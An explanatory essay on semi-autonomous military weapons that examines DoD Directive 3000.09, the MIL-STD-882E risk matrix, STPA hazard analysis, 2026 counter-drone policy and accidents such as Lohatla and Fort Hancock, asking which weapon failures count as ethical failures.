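# Which failures of semi-autonomous military systems are ethical failures: reliability, fail-safe design and human override

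## Semi-autonomous weapons and who sets their limits

An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard. A crew may steer it by radio, even from another continent, software may steer it, or the two may share control. Armed forces use such systems for surveillance, carrying supplies, clearing mines and attacking. With armed systems, lawyers and officials mostly want to know how much of the attack a human decides. The usual terms for describing this come from a US Department of Defense policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

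### Levels of autonomy

"Unmanned" means only that no one is on board. A crew on the ground flies the MQ-9 Reaper, an unmanned American armed drone, picks its targets and fires its missiles. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, classifies remotely operated armed drones as "semi-autonomous".

A semi-autonomous weapon, as the directive defines it, is one that, once activated, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Software may find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon in. One example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a small drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in the online law and policy journal Just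 Security, earlier versions could keep chasing a selected target after the data link failed, though operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive. "Fire and forget" missiles are also semi-autonomous, even those whose seekers lock on only after launch. For these, the operator's selection depends partly on procedure, because crews must fire so that, as far as possible, only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view.

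An operator-supervised weapon picks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. Missile defence is the usual example, because an incoming missile leaves little time for anyone to approve each shot. The trade news site Breaking Defense (2024) counts computer-controlled anti-aircraft and missile defences among the autonomous weapons that already exist. One such defence is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that finds, tracks and fires on incoming missiles in its automatic mode.

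A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention. Such weapons existed before the debate about them began. Israel's Harpy drone has searched for enemy radar transmitters and dived on them since the early 1990s, and according to Just Security, it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as operator-supervised, and the drone can run a whole mission by itself. But according to the company's chief executive in 2023, the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in practice.

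Many people describe these categories as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, does. This shorthand causes confusion about what the directive says. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, a Pentagon official cites the directive as maintaining that a human has always been in the loop, but the phrase appears nowhere in the 2023 text. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, had already made the same point about the earlier version.

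### The other meaning of "semi-autonomous"

Safety engineers use "semi-autonomous" in a different sense. The Pentagon's system safety standard, Military Standard 882E, grades each software function by how much control it has over a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to unintended death, injury or damage. Software is "autonomous" when it controls dangerous hardware and nothing can detect a problem and intervene in time to prevent an accident. It is "semi-autonomous" when an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene, or when the software displays a warning that an operator must act on immediately. Lower grades cover software that shares control with redundant safeguards, software that only informs a decision, and software with no bearing on safety. The grades don't depend on whether the software selects targets, so a program that opens a fuel valve can be autonomous in this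 sense.

The same weapon can be semi-autonomous under weapons policy and autonomous under the safety standard. If a Switchblade loses its link while chasing the vehicle its operator chose, weapons policy still makes it semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. Its guidance software may well be autonomous under the safety standard, because the operator can no longer call it off and, unless the designers fitted an independent cut-out, nothing else can either. A Phalanx gun can be the reverse. It is autonomous under weapons policy because it selects its own targets, but its software can be semi-autonomous under the safety standard, because an independent interlock may have time to stop it from firing into the ship's own mast. The meaning of "semi-autonomous" in a weapon's paperwork therefore depends on which office wrote that page.

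### Who sets limits on a design

The first limits on a weapon are set by the programme office, the team inside a military service that buys it. The office turns what commanders want into requirements that a contractor can build to, such as range, payload, how often the weapon may break down and what it does when it loses radio contact. Most of these are operational limits, set for the sake of the mission, and the people responsible for the mission may trade one against another. An ethical limit, which the designers owe to people the weapon may harm, binds the contractor only if somebody writes it into the requirements, and this step is easy to miss. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,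 report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their requirements did not align with the department's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Pressure for speed is also growing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a small central office, newly empowered to steer spending on unmanned systems, that will try out a buying process built around rapid testing and fielding.

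A safety board is a panel of specialists from outside the programme office. The US Navy has its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, and the other services have equivalents. The programme office presents its hazards and its measures against them, and the board advises whether testing or fielding should go ahead. These boards have traditionally dealt with accidents, such as a warhead that detonates in storage or a missile that launches without a command. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in September 2026 that services may not repeat a safety review of a counter-drone weapon for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo also makes delay a risk for commanders to weigh. Barring repeat reviews is sensible for a gun mount, but software may behave differently over a city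 than over a desert, so its safety depends heavily on what counts as a material change.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its members to conduct a legal review of new weapons to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty, but its Department of Defense conducts such reviews under US policy for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The lawyers examine the weapon and its intended use but cannot examine every future attack, so a commander may still unlawfully use a weapon that passed review.

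Three rules of the law of armed conflict matter most here. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military gain. Precaution requires attackers to spare civilians as far as feasible by checking what the target is, choosing less harmful means, and giving warning where circumstances permit. Even after an attack is approved, attackers must cancel or suspend it if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty is harder to carry out when the operator can no longer reach the weapon.

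The policy review is the fourth and most selective check. Senior officials decide whether the department wants a weapon with this much autonomy, even if it is safe to handle and lawful to use. Directive 3000.09 contains the rules for this review.

### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the department reissued it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change". The directive's stated purpose is to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in the field, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It bans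 no particular weapon, and it does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. Before it is fielded, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary can waive both approvals for urgent military need.

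Operator-supervised systems are exempt from this review if they select only objects, not people, as targets and either defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack or defend deployed unmanned vehicles. Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt, as are semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The Congressional Research Service describes the senior review as covering semi-autonomous systems too, but the directive's text exempts them.

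That exemption gives the label practical value, because a programme office that can call its weapon semi-autonomous needs no signature from the three senior officials, although the department's rules call for it to document why. Commanders may not use the weapon outside its category without specific approval. Outsiders can check little of this. In 2023, officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

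On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI, and also for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that a hasty rewrite that weakened testing and review would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then withdraw basing or overflight rights, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. He asked the Pentagon six questions, including what safeguards protect host-nation civilians and whether the department had staff assigned to civilian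 harm. Horowitz, who had left government by then, told NOTUS that the revision worried him less because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders do have good reason to want weapons that work, but that reason is weaker when a failure would harm only strangers than when it would lose them a mission or a soldier.

The deadline passed on 3 September. Press reports in late September said the new directive had not been released, and no report of its release had appeared by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the department's next steps on unmanned warfare as of 2 December and does not mention a new directive. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public one. Congress may write parts of it into law before a new version is released. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves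 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the senior review a legal requirement and create a record of failures and near misses, while the House draft leaves more to the Pentagon.

### One aircraft, one target group, one radio link

Suppose a reconnaissance drone has filmed six tanks in formation at the edge of a town, and the operator of an armed unmanned aircraft approves only that formation as the target. The aircraft needs twenty minutes to get there. On arrival, its software must find the tanks, decide which to strike first and time the shots, while the operator watches over a radio link and can call off the attack. Hills, weather or an enemy jammer may cut that link at any point.

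Under the directive, this aircraft is semi-autonomous. A "specific target group" means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, not "any tank of this model". The programme office, the safety board and the lawyers will look at the design, but the senior officials will not. The approval is still open to question. Just Security describes a similar case, in which a formation breaks up to seek cover before the drones arrive, and finds no clear answer in the directive on whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one at a time.

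Many other things can go wrong. A missile may stick on its rail. If the link drops, the aircraft may turn for home, leaving the tanks free to shell the operator's own side, or it may continue its attack just as a bus pulls up beside the third tank. The software may mistake a combine harvester for a tank. Or every part may work to specification, but the operator may have approved the wrong vehicles from an old picture. All of these are failures in the Pentagon's broad sense of the word, but some would spoil the mission without wronging anybody. Which ones would be ethical failures?

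## What safety engineers count as a failure

For each case on that list, safety engineers would ask whether something stopped doing its job and whether anybody could get hurt. They have separate words for the two because many failures hurt nobody, and some bad accidents happen while every part is working.

### Words for breaking and words for harm

A failure is the loss of an intended function, whatever the cause. If a missile sticks on its rail, the launcher has failed, whether because of a rusty latch, a software bug or a safety pin that a mechanic forgot to pull. "Malfunction" is a narrower term, meaning that a part or program does not do what its specification calls for, as with the rusty latch. The forgotten pin causes a failure without a malfunction, because the pin holds the missile as its designer intended.

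A failure mode is a particular way of failing. A gun can fail to fire on command, fire without a command, keep firing after the gunner releases the trigger, or swing the wrong way mid-burst. Engineers treat these separately because fixing one can make another worse. A second safety catch makes an accidental shot less likely, but it also adds another way for the gun to fail to fire when the crew needs it.

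Reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function for a stated time under stated conditions. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as Military Standard 882E, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. A gun that never fires is safe but unreliable. If a gun fires every time at the lightest touch of the trigger, it may be very reliable but can endanger its own crew on a bumpy road.

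Safety engineers call unintended death, injury or damage a "mishap", and a condition that could lead to it a "hazard". An aircraft returning with a live missile stuck on its rail is a hazard. If the missile falls onto the runway and kills a mechanic, that is a mishap. Most hazards never become mishaps, and a hazard can exist without any failure. For example, a loaded gun pointing at a barracks is a hazard even if the gun works perfectly.

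All these words apply to an accident on 12 October 2007 at Lohatla, an army training ground in South Africa's Northern Cape. A crew was firing an Oerlikon GDF-005, an anti-aircraft gun with two 35 mm barrels and computerised aiming, in a live-fire exercise. The gun jammed, then opened fire and swung to one side, sending a burst of explosive shells along the line of neighbouring guns. Nine soldiers were killed and fourteen wounded. Early press reports suggested that the computer was at fault, and writers on autonomous weapons still cite the accident as a case of a robot gun going out of control. A military board of inquiry, whose findings came out in January 2008, blamed an undetected mechanical failure, which press reports described as a small sheared pin.

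On that account, the broken pin was the malfunction and an uncommanded swing while firing was the failure mode. The hazard was a loaded gun free to turn towards people, and the nine deaths were the mishap. Lohatla is poor evidence about machines that make decisions, because no software chose those soldiers as targets and an older gun with no computer could have killed them the same way. Somebody may still have been at fault, for missing the problem with the pin or for placing the guns where one could hit the others.

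### Failure in Directive 3000.09

In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense uses "failure" to cover more than broken parts. The term includes any "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", and any inability to perform as intended or designed. The listed causes include malfunctions and coding errors, but also human error, badly designed controls, lost communications, jamming, decoys, enemy tampering with suppliers, and unforeseen battlefield situations. Because the definition includes perceived loss, an operator's mistaken belief that the aircraft has stopped responding also counts as a failure.

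Under the directive's broad definition, meeting the specification does not rule out a failure. If the software attacks a combine harvester, the contractor might answer that the program met its specification, which had no entry for combine harvesters. The contractor could be right that there was no malfunction in the narrow engineering sense, but the directive would still count the attack as a failure. The same word also covers a jammed radio, a stuck missile and a farmer's death, so calling an event a failure does not indicate how much it matters.

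The directive defines the worst cases, unintended engagements, by their result. The term covers force against targets that commanders or operators did not intend, and collateral damage (harm to people and things near the target) beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

The harvester is a clear case, since nobody meant to attack one. A harder case is the operator who approves the wrong vehicles from an old picture. The aircraft strikes the vehicles the operator chose, but the operator chose them only because they looked like tanks. Human error is on the list of causes, so this is a failure, but it is an unintended engagement only if "intend" refers to what the operator took the vehicles to be. That reading fits the directive's purpose better, because the other would exclude human misidentification, which is a common error, from the definition.

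Some civilian deaths fall outside the definition. If a commander foresees that an attack on the tanks will kill two people in a nearby house, judges this proportionate and goes ahead, their deaths are not an unintended engagement. If the judgement was sound and the attack went to plan, they are not a failure in any other sense either.

The directive's glossary also says that to minimise failures, designers must reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". They need not seek the lowest possible risk by building a weapon that never engages. This definition is sensible, since such a weapon would be useless, but it leaves open what level is acceptable and who decides. For system safety, the directive refers readers to 882E.

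### The 2021 guide for unmanned systems

Military Standard 882E covers everything the Pentagon buys, including trucks and buildings. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which updates a 2007 guide, covers unmanned systems specifically. Its 36 short rules, or precepts, fall into three groups. Nine programmatic precepts are for programme managers, who should, for example, check bought-in parts and software upgrades for safety. Twelve operational precepts are for the system's users, such as loading and powering up weapons as late in the sequence as possible. Fifteen design precepts are for engineers, including preventing the system from shooting itself. The precepts are not binding in the way a contract is, and a programme may depart from one if it records an engineering reason and the official responsible for accepting the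 resulting risk approves.

The guide's writers worked from five example mishaps:

- the system operates abnormally or its performance degrades
- a weapon fires or drops when nobody meant it to
- the system fires on unintended targets
- the system damages itself with its own weapon
- the vehicle collides with something

Lohatla belongs under the second or third, and the harvester under the third. The guide also lists thirteen safety concerns that could lead to such mishaps, including lost communications and errors in telling targets apart. It then lists four "performance concerns" about more autonomous systems. The system may encounter conditions unlike its training data, obey someone with no authority over it, act on criteria it derived itself, or carry out its orders in a way that is illegal or unethical for the situation.

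That last concern is the closest the guide comes to an ethical failure, and it is different in kind from a stuck missile. Suppose the operator orders the destruction of the six tanks, and the software calculates that the surest way to destroy the last one is to hit a fuel truck parked between it and a clinic. The order is valid, every part works and the tank is destroyed. An engineer can test whether a missile leaves its rail by firing some missiles, but testing for unethical ways of carrying out an order first requires a list of them, and safety engineers aren't trained in the law and ethics needed to write it. The guide also tells programme offices to build the department's AI ethical principles, such as "reliable" and "governable", into their safety work, but each principle is a single word with about a sentence of explanation.

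### Scoring a risk

Military Standard 882E dates from May 2012 and was revised in September 2023 (Change 1). *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing by two Pentagon engineering officials (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), reports that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. A successor, 882F, had only been proposed at that point, and a safety rule that the Air Force (2026) issued in May still cites 882E.

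Under the standard, engineers list the hazards, score each one, reduce it, and have a named official accept the risk that remains. The score has two parts, and the first, severity, is the worst harm the mishap could reasonably do. A Catastrophic mishap could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. A Critical mishap could cause permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. A Marginal mishap could cause an injury that makes someone miss a day's work or a loss of at least $100,000, and anything less is Negligible.

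Probability has five levels from Frequent to Improbable, and a sixth, Eliminated, for hazards that are no longer there. Improbable generally means less than one chance in a million. Engineers may use measured rates if they have them. If not, they choose the level whose description fits best, and those descriptions are loose ("unlikely, but possible"). The two parts together give a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
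|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The risk level determines who must sign to accept the risk before people are exposed to the hazard. Under Pentagon acquisition rules, only the service's acquisition executive, its most senior weapons buyer, may accept a High risk. A programme executive officer, who runs a group of related programmes, may accept a Serious risk, and the programme manager may accept anything lower. The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept. No number of deaths makes a risk unacceptable by itself, so in practice the protection depends on how senior the signatory is and how much that person cares about the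 possible harm.

In the stuck missile case, the aircraft flies home with the missile, and the hazard is that it drops on landing and explodes. If ground crews keep well clear, so that the chance of a death over the aircraft's whole life is below one in a million, the hazard is rated Catastrophic and Improbable. That is a Medium risk, which the programme manager can accept. The six surviving tanks may go on to kill dozens of soldiers on the operator's own side, but the score excludes those deaths because enemy shelling is not an accident.

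Suppose the service buys fifty harvester aircraft, each of which makes a hundred attacks in its life, and one attack in a thousand kills a civilian whose vehicle the software took for a tank. The severity is Catastrophic, but the probability level depends on whether the analyst uses the standard's descriptions for a single item or for a fleet. A single aircraft has roughly a one in ten chance of making this mistake, which seems to fit "unlikely, but possible", the wording for Remote. The fleet will make it about five times, which fits "will occur several times", the fleet wording for Occasional. The same five deaths are therefore a Serious risk if the analyst considers one aircraft and a High risk if the analyst considers all fifty, and a different official signs for each level. The standard requires programmes to record any numerical definitions they use, so a reviewer can at least see which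 choice they made.

A more basic limitation of the severity scale, for anyone interested in ethics, is that it doesn't measure how bad events are. Its highest category, Catastrophic, covers one death, forty deaths, or a loss of $10 million or more. An MQ-9 Reaper costs more than that, so crashing one into an empty field gets the same severity as killing a person. This does little harm if the aim is to get a senior official's attention, since both events deserve it.

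The procedure also gives the farmer no say in whether a risk is accepted. For High and Serious risks, a "user representative" must formally agree before the official accepts the risk. In a test, this representative comes from the command responsible for the people exposed to the danger, and once the weapon is in the field, the representative speaks for the people who will use it. Those users have more reason to care about a missile that falls on a runway than about a harvester in another country.

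To reduce a risk, engineers must work through remedies in a fixed order. The best remedy is a design without the hazard. Next come design changes that make the mishap less likely or less severe, then devices that interrupt it, then warnings, and finally signs, procedures and training. For the harvester, the best remedy might be a weapon that cannot attack outside the area where the operator saw the tanks, and the last would be a slide about farm machinery in the training course. The standard discourages relying on signs, procedures and training alone when the mishap could kill, and no amount of training can justify rating a hazard as Eliminated.

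The standard treats software differently because past breakdowns are a poor guide to how often a new program will go wrong. Engineers can measure how fast a latch wears out, but a program makes the same mistake every time it receives the same input, and nobody knows in advance how often that input will occur. The standard replaces probability with software control categories, which range from "autonomous" down to "no safety impact". The category and the severity together give a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets how thoroughly the contractor must check the program.

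Target-recognition software that can kill gets index 1 whether it is autonomous in this sense or only semi-autonomous. The contractor must then analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If independent safeguards share control with the software, the index is 2 and the contractor need not analyse the code. If the contractor skips work that index 1 requires, the programme must record the risk as High. This rule works well for ordinary software but less well for a program that learned to recognise tanks from photographs, because an engineer can learn very little from its code about whether it will mistake a harvester for a tank.

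### Are civilians killed in combat mishaps?

At the design stage, the answer is mostly yes. 882E defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. It makes no exception for foreigners or for war, and analysts must consider effects on the public. The farmer's death therefore belongs in the hazard list, but the deaths of the two people in the house near the tanks do not, because the commander foresaw and accepted them as part of a planned attack.

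The 2012 text was nevertheless mainly about the Pentagon's own people. In the foreword, the Pentagon promised to protect "personnel" from accidental death but did not mention enemy or foreign civilians. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces Change 1, the revision that added them, to a 2022 Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as the ability to call off a missile after launch, adjust the size of its explosion, or make an unexploded warhead harmless. The revised foreword lists reducing the risk of civilian harm as one of the department's aims. A new definition of civilian harm covers civilian casualties and damage to civilian property during hostilities and, as far as practicable, wider effects on the services that civilians depend on. Change 1 also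 added requirements about civilian harm to the examples of requirements that a programme must identify and pass down to its subcontractors.

However, none of the changes Hales lists adds a way to score civilian harm. An engineer who wants to rank a damaged water plant against a damaged aircraft still has only the old table. Unless somebody is hurt, that table scores the damage to the water plant only by the repair cost and the lasting harm to the environment.

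What counts as a failure is less clear once the weapon is in use. The armed services report and investigate mishaps under separate rules, chiefly the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), which also covers workplace safety reporting. Under a Department of the Navy reporting chart (2018), the listed accidents are reportable even in a combat zone, unless they result from direct enemy action. That exception would not cover an American missile that hits a farmer's harvester. Still, such charts are mainly for recording injuries to the service's own people and damage to its own equipment. The Pentagon handles harm to civilians separately, under a December 2023 policy that has specialist staff assess and investigate it (DeLuca and Vega, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*, 2024).

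Having two channels would not matter if the findings reached the same engineers. Under 882E, programmes must revise their risk scores when mishap reports or field experience show that a hazard is more likely than they thought. If the harvester deaths are recorded in a civilian-harm file that the programme office never reads, the score stays at Remote and nobody corrects how the software identifies tanks.

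### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A matrix can score only the hazards that somebody has thought of. The traditional methods for finding hazards focus on components. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail and trace the effects up through the system. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work down to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Either method could have found the pin at Lohatla. Both are less good at finding hazards that arise from how people and machines interact when all the components work.

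One such accident happened in late February 2026 near Fort Hancock, Texas, on the Mexican border. The US military used a laser to shoot down a drone that looked threatening but belonged to Customs and Border Protection (CBP). CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* reports that the agency had not told the Pentagon its aircraft would be there. The report calls this a misfire but describes no fault in the laser, which hit the drone the military meant to hit. A list of the laser's possible internal faults would therefore not have included this accident.

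System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding accidents of this sort. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it, and she and John Thomas describe it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, gives commands to something else and gets information back. Accidents happen when the commands don't fit the situation.

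The analyst starts by naming the losses, meaning whatever the people with a stake in the system are unwilling to accept. Deaths and wrecked aircraft are common entries, but a failed mission can be one too. From the losses the analyst derives hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. For the armed aircraft, one would be that it continues its attack after its information about the target has gone stale. The analyst then draws the control structure. Here a commander directs an operator, who directs the mission software, which directs the missile, and reports flow back up the chain. For every command in the drawing, the analyst looks for four kinds of unsafe control action:

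1. The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires. A bus pulls up beside the third tank, and the operator doesn't call off the attack.
2. The controller gives a command that is dangerous in the circumstances. The software launches a missile at the harvester.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The operator calls off the attack two seconds after the missile has left.
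4. A continuous command stops too soon or goes on too long. The software keeps steering the missile at a tank that has driven into the market square.

The last step is to ask how each unsafe action could happen. The operator might fail to call off the attack because the radio broke, the video lags by several seconds, the bus is outside the camera's view, or the screen shows the attack as complete. Only the first of these causes involves a broken part. At Fort Hancock, the border agency gave no notice of its flight, which is the first kind of unsafe action, and the military fired, which is the second. A shared display of friendly drones might have prevented this, but a stronger or better-made laser would not have.

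Because the analyst chooses which losses STPA examines, they can include ethical ones. The first could be that the aircraft unlawfully kills someone. At every later step, the analyst would then look for ways this could happen, including ways that involve the aircraft doing exactly what its specification calls for. An engineer could trace the risk raised in the 2021 guide, that orders are carried out in illegal or unethical ways, to a particular command and a particular gap in information. But STPA allows this entry without requiring it. If a programme office lists only the loss of the aircraft and the loss of the mission, even a careful analysis will cover only how to prevent those two losses.

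STPA also produces no probabilities. Leveson doesn't see this as a loss, because she considers most figures for software errors and human mistakes to be guesses. But an official who must sign for a High or a Serious risk still needs a level, so a programme that uses STPA must get one from the matrix. The harvester needs both methods, because engineers are more likely to list it if they use STPA, and its risk level in the matrix determines who must sign for it.

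### Delay as a risk

All these methods count the danger of having and using a weapon, but Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 told officials to count the danger of not having one. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo bars repeat safety reviews and requires those who approve counter-drone weapons to treat their own delays as operational risks. ExecutiveGov adds that an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone office. A requester who gets no answer within 30 days must notify Hegseth's front office. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need, and where tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals before the paperwork is finished.

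A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance followed on 5 November. Officials must now record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The new text also removes a line that would have had a deputy general counsel for unmanned programmes help coordinate reviews before fielding. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's top lawyers through the task force's legal adviser. This is an odd route, because the task force exists to get these weapons into use quickly.

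There is a good case for the memo. Drones have been flying over American bases, and in January 2026 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) warned the department's leaders about gaps in their protection. If an enemy drone kills soldiers because approval for a jammer took nine months, 882E does not count the deaths as a mishap, because the enemy caused them deliberately. A reviewer who thinks only about mishaps will always find it safer to wait. The memo corrects that bias and makes the task force a shared store of hazard assessments and approved remedies, so that one service can learn from another's tests. It also has limits, since the official announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, states that the memo does not authorise violations of law or compromises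 to the safety of the public or of service members.

Supporters can also point to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*, which reported in September 2026 that a laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, while the number of drones probing the border fell by three quarters. The figures suggest that the weapon works when it is in place, although they come from military officials and cover a very short period, and drone operators may have moved or waited.

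The case against begins about two weeks before the Fort Hancock accident, when the border agency used a military anti-drone laser near El Paso, in the same part of Texas. *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026) reports that this happened before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Pentagon had met to review the possible effects on air traffic. The FAA, which had not agreed to the laser's use, closed the airspace over the city up to 18,000 feet, which shut the airport for about eight hours. CBS News reports that the laser's target had been a party balloon. After Fort Hancock, three senior House Democrats blamed the White House for sidestepping a bill to train operators and improve coordination between agencies. The government replied, in a joint statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military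 used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), that the shot took place far from populated areas and commercial aircraft. *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026) reports that the two agencies did not agree to test the lasers together until March, after the FAA had closed Texas airspace twice.

Near El Paso, the problem was plainly haste, since the laser was used before a review that officials had already planned. Fort Hancock is weaker evidence against the memo, because a second safety review of the same laser would probably have examined the same beam, power supply and interlocks and found them in order.

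The memo's treatment of refusals is more worrying. An official who says no must explain it in writing, and the refusal is recorded as a risk, but the memo doesn't require an official who says yes to record what might go wrong, although 882E still requires someone to accept the known hazards. This gives a reviewer with doubts about a weapon a personal reason to keep quiet. It would be fairer to make officials estimate both how many drones are likely to get through during a month's delay and how many friendly aircraft or bystanders the weapon is likely to hit if it goes out now.

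Whether reviewers can repeat a review also depends on what they accept as a material change. Reviewers who look only at the hardware would find no change when a laser moves from an empty test range to a busy border. An STPA analyst would look at the whole control structure and count another agency's drones in the same airspace as a material change, so the weapon would need a new review before anyone switches it on.

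## What makes a failure an ethical one

Under Directive 3000.09, a stuck missile and an attack that kills a farmer are both failures. Most people would call the farmer's death a different kind of failure, but the difference is harder to define. The obvious criteria, that somebody got hurt or that somebody broke the law, fit some real accidents badly.

### Operational limits and ethical limits

In *Building a Better WarBot*, Robert Sparrow (2008), a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argued that people who design unmanned systems help to determine who lives and dies in a war, and so must respect ethical limits as well as operational ones. He grouped the issues under two headings. "Building safe systems" covers danger to operators, mechanics, friendly troops and, less obviously, enemy civilians. Sparrow holds that an unmanned system should be at least as safe as a crewed one that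 could do the same job about as well. For bomb disposal, this standard favours robots so strongly that he considers their use obligatory where possible. "Designing for the law of armed conflict" covers whether the system lets its users tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and keep force proportionate, and whether investigators can later establish who was responsible for what.

Safety, on Sparrow's account, is at first mostly a technical problem. Engineers can fit a better latch without settling a moral dispute. Safety becomes an ethical problem when improving one kind of it means giving up something else of value. A sophisticated robot, for example, breaks down less often, so soldiers less often have to finish its job themselves. But it also costs more, and commanders are more willing to send soldiers under fire to recover an expensive machine. Troops can abandon a cheaper robot, but it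 will fail more often. To choose between them, an engineer has to decide how much each person's risk counts.

Sparrow also describes a robot that clears mines. Once it has swept a field, soldiers expect the field to be safe, and relying on the robot puts their lives at risk if it has missed a mine. Missing a mine is an operational failure, because the robot's whole job was to find mines, but the same event can also be an ethical failure, because someone may lose a leg.

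Three questions help separate the limits: to whom the designers owe each limit, who may waive it, and whether the value of the mission can outweigh it.

The designers of an aircraft owe the armed service that ordered it a certain range. The service may give up a hundred kilometres of that range to carry a heavier warhead, so the limit is purely operational. The designers owe the farmer a different limit, that the aircraft should not attack harvesters. A general who thinks the mission is worth the risk has no right to waive this limit, because it is owed to the farmer.

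Some defenders of drone strikes have argued that the people at risk consent to them, claiming that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drones to the Pakistani army, which did more damage. Sparrow (2016) replies in *Robots and respect* that people who must choose between two foreign or hostile forces, each of which may kill them, choose under coercion, so their preference is not consent. That seems right, although the preference is still useful evidence about which weapon does less harm.

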